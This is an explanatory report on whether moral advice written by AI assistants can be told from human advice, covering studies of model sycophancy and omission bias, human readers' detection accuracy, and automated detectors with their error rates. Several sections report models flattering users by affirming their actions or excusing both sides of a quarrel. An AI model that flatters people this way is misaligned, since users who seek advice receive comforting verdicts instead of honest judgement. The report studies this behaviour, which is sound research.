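They attribute the elevated language to alignment training and call it "moral ventriloquism". Their data give this explanation limited support. General-purpose models used a richer moral vocabulary than one tuned for writing code, but the type of training had no significant overall effect on the stage, and the study did not compare any model with its own base version. Models of very different sizes and from different makers give similar high-minded reasons, so those reasons might help show that a machine wrote an answer while giving little help in identifying which one.

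### Siding with the person who asks

An adviser's verdict might be harder to disguise than its tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On the 3,027 general advice questions, people affirmed the action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, which apparently means 48 percentage points, because the headline figure of 49% matches the average of three percentage-point differences.

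If so, the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time. An affirming reply would favour a machine author by a little over 2 to 1, and a disapproving reply would favour a human author by nearly 5 to 1. But a typical model gave a clear verdict on only about 900 of the questions, so most replies would provide no such evidence.

A more dramatic figure comes from 2,000 posts on "Am I the Asshole?" where readers had blamed the poster. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for humans. The human rate is zero because the posts were chosen for that verdict, so it reflects the crowd's decision and not the range of comments beneath a post. Individual readers may well have defended the poster and been outvoted, so one affirming reply does not prove that a machine wrote it.

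In the 2025 study by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, models limited to a one-word verdict excused 44% of the posters whom readers had blamed, but they also blamed 25% of those whom readers had excused. The second rate varied by model and reached 47% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, so "sides with the user" does not describe every model.

Klem and Peters tested for flattery without relying on the crowd. They gave each model 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each party's point of view, and counted how often it told both parties that they were not at fault. On the chat websites, the rate ranged from 21% for Gemini to 45% for ChatGPT. DeepSeek's rate was 43% on its website but 82% through its programming interface. Klem and Peters did not ask people to judge both versions, so there is no human rate for comparison, and a person who heard only one side might also be swayed by it. The results show that the models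 are inconsistent, but they cannot be used to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of advice.

### A preference for inaction and for "no"

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to the same 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. Van Nuenen's models may have had the same tendency, since leaving a partner is an action and staying is not.

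Some dilemmas set a person's own interest against other people's, such as whether to leave a hated job that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models tested also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. At those rates, advice to quit the job would be strong evidence of a human author, at least against those four models, because people would give it more than 60 times as often. Advice to stay would be only weak evidence of a machine, since the models would give it about twice as often as people.

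The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I tell my mother?" and "Should I keep this from my mother?", which would leave the woman with no advice. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models.

These gaps are large for an experiment but give little help in identifying an author. If they measure how far "no" outnumbered "yes", people answered "no" about 52% of the time and the most biased model about 67%. That model is then only about 1.3 times as likely as a person to answer "no". It would take about a hundred independent answers, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the model wrote them.

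This research offers better evidence about training than van Nuenen's comparison. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The base version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the biases, but something in the chatbot training probably does. Like earlier comparisons of base and tuned models, this one does not separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the example answers the model was trained on beforehand.

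The results also rest on a narrow set of cases. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a newer test of omission bias, objects that the earlier work used only 13 paired scenarios and few families of models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". A pattern that depends on such details would be a poor way to identify machine-written advice.

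### Whether a verdict identifies better than a tone

In a single reply, tone is usually better evidence of machine authorship than the verdict. Nearly every reply has a tone, but many give no verdict, and a verdict is often one of only two options, both of which people also choose. The inconsistencies that most distinguish models, such as excusing both parties or answering "no" to opposite questions, appear only when the same adviser answers more than once.

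Verdicts are more useful as evidence of machine authorship when someone can question the adviser repeatedly. A moderator who suspected that an account was automated could send it both sides of an invented quarrel, or ask the same question in opposite forms. Verdicts may also be harder to change than style. Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that instructions reduced validation and indirect language more easily than they corrected models' moral judgements. When users asked for direct advice, "even if critical", GPT-4o still excused 41% of the posters whom readers had blamed, down from 52%.

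The woman with the thieving brother has only one reply, so if the adviser says that her feelings make sense and she has done nothing wrong, she can't tell whether the same adviser would have reassured her brother.

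## Whether readers can tell who wrote moral advice

The woman with the thieving brother has only one reply and no detection software, so she can only compare the reply with her own idea of how machines write. Psychologists have tested how well readers can recognize machine writing this way, but mostly with short explanations of why an act is wrong. Tests with real advice are rarer, and their results conflict.

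### Picking GPT-4 out of a pair

Aharoni and colleagues took their human answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course and kept the best one for each of the ten acts. For GPT-4 they used the first answer it gave. Its early attempts were much longer than the students' answers, so the researchers set a limit of 600 characters. The final machine answers averaged 405 characters and the human ones 324.

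A sample of 286 US adults, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, read the ten pairs without knowing that a machine had written any of the passages. For each pair, they said which writer seemed more virtuous, more intelligent, fairer and so on. They preferred GPT-4 on seven of the ten measures, most clearly on intelligence, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias.

The researchers then asked participants who had probably written the answers. Participants could choose high-school students, undergraduates or graduate students in philosophy, or type in another source. More than half chose undergraduates, and only seven people (2.5%) named AI. More would probably have suspected a machine if the list had mentioned one, and people have since had years to get used to machine prose. Still, forum readers also have to think of the possibility unprompted.

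Finally, the researchers told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. On average, 71% of choices were correct, although the researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. The share ranged from 58% for an answer about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop.

In the experiment, 80.1% of participants were right on more than half of the pairs. Someone guessing at random would have a 38% chance of doing that, so the figure is impressive, but it does not mean that participants recognised 80.1% of the machine answers.

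Even 71% is higher than the same readers could score on single replies, because a pair lets them compare. The earlier formula for overlapping scores gives a rough estimate of the difference. If each reader has an impression of how machine-like a text is, the success rate on pairs equals the AUROC of those impressions, and 71% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8. For a single text, the best cut-off is halfway between the human and machine averages, *d*/2 from each, so the share of correct answers is Φ(*d*/2), or about 65%.

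Aharoni and colleagues also edited the texts in ways that may have affected the result. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers, which removed mistakes that might have identified a student's work. They deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which had opened almost all of GPT-4's answers. Readers who saw the same opening ten times would probably have noticed the pattern. But in a single answer, the phrase might have made GPT-4 harder to spot, since later research suggests that readers take the first person as a sign of a human writer.

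### Judging one answer at a time

In later research, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026, *A moral Turing test*) asked readers to judge one answer at a time. The answers were to 60 scenarios from earlier psychological research. Some had no moral content, such as whether to buy a computer now or wait for a promotion. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The rest were "personal" dilemmas, where the harm was more direct, such as whether to push someone off a bridge if that is the only way to stop the boxcar.

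Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a reason. The researchers also collected thirty answers to each scenario from text-davinci-002 and thirty from text-davinci-003, two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation. In the main experiments, 153 new participants each judged about 45 answers. They knew that some came from a machine and earned a small bonus for each correct identification. They were right 64% of the time when the machine answers came from text-davinci-002 and 71% when they came from text-davinci-003.

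The 64% is close to the 65% that the calculation from GPT-4's pairs predicts for single texts. If readers misjudged human and machine answers equally often, their verdict of "machine" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 (64/36) for the older model and about 2.4 (71/29) for the newer one. If a machine writes one in ten of the replies on the woman's forum, her impression that a machine wrote hers should raise the probability from 10% to between 17% and 21%.

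Readers tended to attribute an answer to a person if it was short, contained typing errors or used the first person. They also correctly took the word "appropriate" as a sign of a machine. The scenarios asked whether it was appropriate to do something, and the models often repeated the question before answering it. For example, text-davinci-003 began one answer by saying that it was not appropriate to leave an injured man by the road to protect leather upholstery. The word was a useful clue in this experiment but would be less useful for answers to the woman's question, which doesn't contain it.

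The more general cues conflict in the two replies she might receive. The forum commenter's answer is short, which suggests a person, but never uses the first person. The assistant's answer is longer and has no errors, but it opens with "I'm sorry". A reader who relied on the pronoun would get both authors wrong.

Readers identified text-davinci-003's answers, and the human answers mixed in with them, more accurately in both kinds of moral dilemma than in the scenarios without moral content. The type of scenario had no significant effect with text-davinci-002. The newer model may have written more formally and repetitively when the question was serious, as the answer about the upholstery suggests.

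### Whether preference tuning made the newer model easier to spot

The two models differ in a way that bears on the effect of preference tuning. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-002 went through supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that had received high scores. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. (The model in OpenAI's *davinci-002* has a confusingly similar name but is a base model.)

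Readers identified text-davinci-003 more easily, as we would expect if preference tuning gives a model a more recognisable style. The gap of seven percentage points is unlikely to be chance, because the effect sizes Garcia and colleagues report imply that it is about three and a half times its standard error.

The comparison is still only suggestive. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers that people had scored highly, so human preferences shaped both models. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two. With only one model of each kind, any other difference between them could explain the gap.

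Length, typing errors and use of the first person affected readers' guesses more for text-davinci-003's set of answers than for text-davinci-002's. This may be because the newer model wrote longer, less personal answers with fewer typing errors. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured padded answers, so tuning against such a model could have made length a better clue to machine authorship. Length is still a weak clue, because a user can remove it by asking for two sentences.

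### Comparisons with professional advisers

Students and online volunteers may be easier to tell from an assistant than people who give advice for a living. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In another study by the same team, 501 people also preferred GPT-3.5's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though by a small margin.

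Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Ratings by members of the public are weak evidence for this conclusion. They show that readers liked the advice, but readers can like advice that overlooks something important.

Readers' guesses about the source are more relevant to this question. The Decoder reports that participants in both of the team's studies "often identified" the machine-written text. If that is right, GPT-4o's writing differed noticeably from even a distinguished human adviser's. But "often" could mean 60% of the time, which would give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, or 90%, which would give a ratio of 9.

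However, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, cite earlier work in which people could not distinguish ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of several professional sources, including *The Ethicist*. They also note that GPT-4o's training data may overlap with the columns that Dillion's team used. The model could therefore have learned from Appiah's own answers. This possibility weakens the comparison of quality, but such learning would tend to make the machine's advice harder to recognise, so it can't explain why readers often identified it.

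The conflict matters because *The Ethicist* is the closest available test of whether careful human advisers write without the stylistic marks of an AI assistant. The results may differ because the models wrote differently. Meincke and colleagues suggest that readers identified GPT-4 in the experiment with undergraduates partly because nobody had told it to write like a human expert. Regular readers might also recognise a newspaper columnist's personal style, so people who can tell a model's advice from Appiah's might not be able to tell it from an unknown counsellor's.

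### Better reasoning or a better style

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that readers may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they seemed better than the students'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a comment in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, attributes the favourable ratings to style. The two explanations are compatible, since polished wording could make an answer seem wiser, and readers could then take that as a sign that a machine wrote it.

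They have different consequences for the woman, however. If readers recognise a machine by the quality of its reasons, they could still suspect a thoughtful aunt who writes plainly, and telling the model to be blunt might not disguise it. If they recognise it by its wording, changing the wording could hide the model, and they might instead suspect an aunt with a polished style.

Participants cited differences in both style and content. About 70% said the machine's answers differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. Only 48% ticked a difference in how rational the explanations were, but 68% described a machine answer as more rational or less emotional at least once in their free comments. People gave these reasons only after learning that a chatbot was involved, so they may have been justifying a guess. More than a third ticked grammar, even though the researchers had corrected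 it.

Comparing two kinds of act within the experiment is a better test of whether people identified the machine by the perceived superiority of its answers. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbery at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for the harmful acts, so if superiority were the main clue, they should also have identified the machine more often for those acts. They identified it slightly less often, in about 70% of judgements compared with 73% for the broken conventions. This result counts against superiority as a clue but, with only five acts of each kind, can't rule it out.

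Garcia and colleagues found further evidence that readers don't treat good moral reasoning as a sign of AI. Their participants said whether they agreed with each answer's verdict and with its reasoning. They agreed more with text-davinci-003 than with people in personal dilemmas, but more with people on questions with no moral content. Participants tended to agree less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether a person or the model had actually written them. If they had treated good moral reasoning as a sign of AI, they should instead have attributed the answers they found convincing to the machine.

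Garcia and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias against AI, perhaps a form of loyalty to one's own group. Readers could also have disliked an answer first and then decided that no person would have written it. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because participants formed their own beliefs about the source. To test for bias, researchers would need to randomly label the same answer "human" for some readers and "AI" for others. In personal dilemmas, the pattern was statistically clear only for the set that included text-davinci-002.

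These results do not directly contradict GPT-4's high ratings for intelligence, because a reader can find an answer intelligent and still disagree with its verdict.

Style explains how readers guess the source of moral advice better than it explains why they approve of it. In Garcia and colleagues' main experiments, length, typing errors and use of the first person all influenced guesses about the source, but none had a significant effect on agreement. Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain some, but not all, of its higher ratings. When Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, readers who did not know the sources still preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of choices.

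Some evidence points the other way. Readers preferred machine answers to personal dilemmas, but this preference disappeared after Garcia and colleagues had another model shorten text-davinci-002's answers and add typing errors. However, the rewriting simplified the ideas as well as changing the style. A cleaner experiment would swap the wording of the students' and GPT-4's answers while keeping the reasons in each, then check whether readers' ratings and guesses about who wrote the answers depended on the reasons or the wording.

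### Readers with practice

Some people do far better than the participants in these experiments. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each human article, a model wrote another with the same title and subtitle and about the same length. The freelancers saw the articles one at a time in random order, marked suspicious passages and wrote a paragraph explaining each decision.

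Four of the readers never used language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o, they labelled 56.7% of the machine texts as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. They were nearly guessing, but their average confidence was 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Five other readers often used language models for writing work such as editing and copywriting. They correctly identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mistook 3.3% of the human-written ones for machine writing. The researchers gave them no training and no feedback on their mistakes.

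| Readers | Human writers | Machine writer | What readers judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Aharoni and colleagues) | Undergraduates | GPT-4 | Pairs of short answers | 71% |
| UK and US adults (Garcia and colleagues) | Online volunteers | text-davinci-002 | Single short answers | 64% |
| UK and US adults (Garcia and colleagues) | Online volunteers | text-davinci-003 | Single short answers | 71% |
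| Little or no use of AI for writing (Russell and colleagues) | Professional journalists | GPT-4o | Single articles | 52% |
| Frequent use of AI for writing (Russell and colleagues) | Professional journalists | GPT-4o | Single articles | 95% |

Readers without much experience of AI writing did worst in the test that gave them the most text. This is probably because the human texts in that test came from journalists and their editors, who produce clean, orderly prose that readers can mistake for a machine's if they treat polish as a sign of AI. The table can't establish this, since the studies also differ in models and subjects, and the 52% comes from only four people. But the explanation fits the finding that some readers could not tell ChatGPT from professional advisers.

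In Russell and colleagues' study, a practised reader's judgement that an article was machine-written was much stronger evidence than an inexperienced reader's. The likelihood ratio was about 28 for practised readers and about 1.1 for inexperienced ones. A ratio of 28 would raise a 10% initial probability to about 76%, but this ratio is uncertain because it rests on only five false accusations in 150 judgements of human articles.

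It is less clear why the practised readers did so well. One of the researchers' first five freelancers used AI daily for editing and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to that freelancer, and they did nearly as well. Their skill could come from using AI, but people who edit for a living may also read more closely. In the experiment with GPT-4 and the undergraduates, recent experience of talking to language models had no detectable link with accuracy. But few of those participants used such models much, and asking a chatbot questions is different from correcting its drafts.

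### What practised readers notice

Inexperienced readers often looked for the wrong things. They treated any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, whereas experienced readers knew specific words that AI uses often, such as "testament" and "crucial". Inexperienced readers also thought that people were more likely than machines to write grammatically, although people make more mistakes. They attributed anything neutral in tone to AI, and so often wrongly accused journalists of using it.

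The practised readers also noticed predictable structures and vaguely hopeful endings. Some observed that journalists repeat "says", while models use words such as "notes" and "explains" instead. Most of these signs are found in articles. A reply to the woman would have nobody to quote, but it might well end hopefully, for example by assuring her that wanting to be fair "says a lot about you".

How well knowledge of typical AI vocabulary works depends on the model. One experienced reader who relied heavily on it caught 96.7% of GPT-4o's articles and flagged no human-written ones. On a set with articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which this reader had never used, the reader caught 80% of the AI articles but also flagged 30% of the human-written ones. An AI article was then only about 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as a human one, a likelihood ratio little better than an ordinary reader's for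 text-davinci-003. Three other readers who were new to Claude still caught nearly all its articles, so the problem was this reader's method.

One of the five practised readers did badly on articles by o1-pro, a model OpenAI released during the research. That reader caught only 5 out of 30, having relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer, while the other four still caught at least 90%. Individual readers were therefore less dependable than the group's results suggest, and a reader's success with one model doesn't guarantee success with the next.

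Voting corrected most of these errors. The majority verdict of the five experienced readers was wrong on one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to avoid detection. A vote helps when individuals are usually right and make different mistakes. If five readers were each right 95% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be wrong about once in 900 articles. If each were right 52% of the time, the majority would be right only 54% of the time. In practice, inexperienced readers share assumptions about how machines write, so a whole forum could agree on the wrong author.

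### From articles to a short reply

Russell and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of writing, such as social media posts, and the length of their articles probably helped readers. The practised readers' results on GPT-4o correspond to a *d* of about 3.3. If clues occur independently and at a steady rate, *d* grows with the square root of a text's length. Cutting an 800-word article to a 100-word reply would then reduce *d* to about 1.2 and a reader's accuracy to about 72%. Accuracy could be higher if the clues cluster in openings and endings, which even a short reply has, or lower because many of the words that practised readers associate with AI would rarely appear in a message about a bank account.

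Moral advice might offer practised readers other clues. Assistants validate and hedge far more often than the people in Cheng, Yu and colleagues' collection of advice, and someone who edits AI drafts all day may know these habits well. A direct test would be to give practised readers short replies from assistants, forum members and counsellors to the same personal problems, and record how often they mistake each human group's replies for AI writing.

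The same features may mislead less experienced readers. Garcia and colleagues found that people associate cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" with AI, although the models in their experiments were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for many. The US adults who judged GPT-4's answers likewise expected a machine to be more rational and less emotional. But AI assistants often validate people's feelings, so a reader who expects a machine to be cold could attribute the forum commenter's "He's stealing from her" to the machine and the assistant's "I'm sorry you're carrying this" to a person.

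## What automated detectors can conclude from one piece of advice

Software can weigh hundreds of small clues that a person reading a reply would never notice. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on articles and essays. A forum reply contains much less evidence, and detectors did far worse in the closest available test on such replies.

Most detectors are either zero-shot detectors or trained classifiers. Zero-shot detectors use an ordinary language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, so they need no examples of machine writing. Trained classifiers learn to distinguish human from machine writing using labelled examples of both.

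### Measuring how predictable the words are

Fast-DetectGPT is a widely used zero-shot detector. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, start from the idea that language models favour words that are likely in their context, while people choose words to express what they mean. The detector runs the text through a scoring model, which need not be the model that wrote it. For each position in the text, the scoring model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The detector then compares the words that actually appear with what the scoring model would have expected:

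score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actual words, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation this sum would have if each word were drawn at random from the scoring model's probabilities. Subtracting μ matters because some passages are predictable no matter who writes them. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine passages typically scored around 3 and human passages close to 0.

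As a simplified example, suppose a text has 100 words and the scoring model always assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three options for the next word. Their natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, so the average per word is −0.90 and the variance is 0.315. For the whole text, μ is −89.8 and σ is √31.5, or about 5.6. A writer who picks the three options 60, 30 and 10 times scores exactly 0. A writer who picks them 78, 20 and 2 times has a log p(x) of −68.5 and scores 3.8.

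The second writer's proportions come from the earlier formula for typicality bias, which turns 60, 30 and 10 into about 78, 20 and 2 when γ is 2. Tuning that favours expected wording could therefore raise a text's score. But a program that chose words with exactly the scoring model's probabilities would score about 0 on average, so the score measures a preference for likely words and is only indirect evidence that a machine wrote the text. A person who relies on stock phrases may have the same preference.

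Short texts are harder to classify because the gap between log p(x) and μ grows in proportion to a text's length, while σ grows only with the square root of the length. If the second writer stopped after 25 words, the score would fall from 3.8 to 1.9. The first writer's score would still vary by chance by about one point either way, so the two writers' scores would overlap much more.

### Learning from labelled texts

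To build a trained classifier, developers usually collect texts from before the release of ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by people, and have models write or rewrite texts on the same subjects. They then train a language model to score the machine texts higher than the human ones. Finally, they run it on human texts it has not seen and choose a cut-off that flags only a small share of them, such as 1%.

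A classifier of this kind can learn any difference between the two sets of texts, including differences that disappear with the next model. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured this problem in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They then trained detectors on the results, with cut-offs that flagged 1% of human abstracts.

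Detectors trained on the model version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 of the 20 later versions, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a new kind of model from Meta. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest versions also did poorly on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

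Differences in vocabulary largely explained the pattern. The more the word frequencies of two versions differed, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

Keeping a detector for every version would not solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors together, they caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes. If each had wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts independently, the figure would have been about 21%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

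A change of genre can also make detectors less accurate. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) uses Fast-DetectGPT to study Reddit partly because trained classifiers usually learn from news and essays and do worse on conversation.

### How well current detectors do on longer texts

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It covers 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The commercial detector Pangram caught 97% of the texts written entirely by a model and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, so this is not an independent test.

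Nakajima and Mizuno tested an earlier version of Pangram on their abstracts. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. On scientific abstracts, a flag from Pangram was therefore strong evidence that a model had worked on the text, but a new model could have worked on an abstract without Pangram flagging it.

In a smaller check, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a benchmark that includes Reddit posts, news and abstracts, and neither detector flagged any of them. That is encouraging for forum writing, but only some of the texts came from Reddit, and 200 texts cannot rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%.

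General-purpose assistants have become good detectors too. Desai and colleagues asked each model to list its observations about a text before deciding who had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On the full collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, matching Pangram, and flagged one of the 9,687 human-written ones.

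In their explanations, these models cited hedged assertions as a sign of machine prose and openly stated morals as a sign of machine ideas. Those may be good clues in a news article, but a careful counsellor hedges, and a priest might well state a moral. A detector that wrongly flagged almost no journalists could therefore wrongly flag many more people who give advice for a living.

### Short replies and forum advice

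There appears to be no published test of current detectors on counsellors' answers or on replies to moral dilemmas. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran the closest test in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, to find out whether detectors could recognise machine-written replies on Reddit. They sampled 300 pre-ChatGPT posts from advice and support communities, including the relationship forum van Nuenen studied, and had four models reply as if someone had pasted the question into a chatbot.

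Fast-DetectGPT separated GPT-4o's replies from real comments with an AUROC of 0.79. For Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, its scores were between 0.55 and 0.66, not far above guessing. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that uses two language models, did better:

| Model that wrote the reply | Binoculars, AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.70 |

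Even with a score of 0.94, a detector would miss many machine-written replies if it had to avoid false accusations. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for hedging scores, a cut-off that flags 1% of human replies would catch about 44% of GPT-4o's replies and about 6% of GLM-5.2's.

Fast-DetectGPT was much better at recognising whole posts that the same models had written from a title, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.97. One possible reason is that a reply depends on the question. The words "your brother" and "her money" are easy to predict from the woman's post, but the scoring model is given only the answer. It can therefore assign these words a low probability, which lowers the score. Ibrahim and Zaki did not test this explanation, and a difference in length might also contribute.

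They scored only texts with at least 200 characters, and just 45% of comments in the support communities were that long. The blunt forum commenter's reply to the woman, at about 120 characters, would have been too short. La Cava and colleagues set a stricter minimum of 250 tokens, which removed about three-quarters of their 38 million comments and would have removed the assistant's 59-word reply.

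A classifier trained on similar material can have some success even with very short texts. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), the best classifier's AUROC was only about 7.5% higher on social media posts of more than 150 characters than on posts of about 50.

Pangram or a frontier model might also do much better than Binoculars on forum advice. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, so comments can carry a lot of information about their authors. The model's success depended on how familiar it was with the person. The result also does not show that the model can tell whether a person wrote a comment, because the researchers asked it for a human author in every case.

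### How often a flag is right

Suppose a moderator runs a detector on 1,000 replies to moral questions. The detector catches 95% of machine-written replies and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

Whether a flag is likely to be right depends on how many of the replies machines wrote. If a detector flags 95% of machine-written replies and 1% of human ones, and machines wrote 100 of 1,000 replies, it flags 95 of those and 9 of the 900 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If machines wrote only 10, it flags 9 or 10 of those and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so only about 49% of its flags are right. The detector is equally good in both cases, and a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 95, but those odds start at 1 to 9 in the first case and 1 to 99 in the second.

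Both shares are plausible for Reddit, at least in the recent past. La Cava and colleagues studied 51 communities between 2022 and 2024 and found that machine-written comments were usually rare but reached up to 9% in some communities in some months. They counted only texts that Fast-DetectGPT scored as almost certainly machine-written, so they probably missed many. The share may also have grown since 2024. Communities about suicide and mental health had very few such comments, so a flag there would have been less reliable than elsewhere.

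The next table applies the same calculation to other detectors. The second row uses Desai and colleagues' results for Pangram, with the highest plausible false positive rate given their sample. The last two rows use the estimates for Binoculars on replies.

| Detector and text | Machine texts caught | False positive rate | Flags that are right if 10% are machine-written | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
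| The moderator's detector | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% |
| Pangram on longer texts | 97% | 0.03% | 99.7% | 97% |
| Binoculars on GPT-4o's replies | 44% | 1% | 83% | 31% |
| Binoculars on GLM-5.2's replies | 6% | 1% | 38% | 5% |

When a detector's false positive rate is as low as Pangram's, the rarity of machine-written text hardly affects how reliable a positive result is. The usual warning about base rates therefore applies less to the best detectors of 2026 than to earlier ones, if the low rate holds for the kind of text being tested. Nobody seems to have shown that it holds for short moral advice.

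Error rates can also differ between groups of writers, which an average does not show. Bao and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and others, warned that detectors based on language models may flag non-native English writers more often. The Fast-DetectGPT formula suggests a reason: someone with a smaller English vocabulary may choose the most likely word more often, which raises the score. No comparable error rates seem to be available for current detectors, and Pangram's very low rates are not broken down by native and non-native writers.

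A low overall false positive rate could hide a much higher rate for some writers. Suppose a tenth of the forum's members are non-native writers. The moderator's detector wrongly flags 5.5% of the replies they write themselves, but only 0.5% of the replies other members write themselves, so the overall false positive rate is 1%. If machines wrote 10% of the replies posted by each group, about 95% of the flags on native writers would be right, compared with 66% of those on non-native writers. A moderator who knew only the overall rate would trust the flags on both groups equally.

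### Whether detection has a theoretical limit

No detector can tell human and machine text apart if the two do not differ. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to derive a limit on every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

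The texts that score above a detector's cut-off are one such set. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch no more than 21% of machine texts. Applying this limit at every cut-off and adding up the area under the resulting curve gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a total variation distance of 0.2, no detector could score above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, however much data its developers had.

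A detector with a low AUROC can still flag some texts reliably. Suppose a fifth of an assistant's replies contain something that no person would write, and the rest are indistinguishable from human replies. TV is then 0.2. An ideal detector would have an AUROC of only 0.6, because it could do no better than chance on the other four-fifths, but it could flag that fifth without ever flagging a human reply. The bound limits how many machine texts a detector can catch at a given false positive rate, but a few texts may still be identifiable with certainty.

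Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to become harder as models improved. They supported this with simulations and with estimates for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose larger versions produced text closer to human writing. Results for longer texts have contradicted this expectation. A detector can catch 97% of machine texts while flagging almost no human ones only if TV is about 0.97 or more for those texts.

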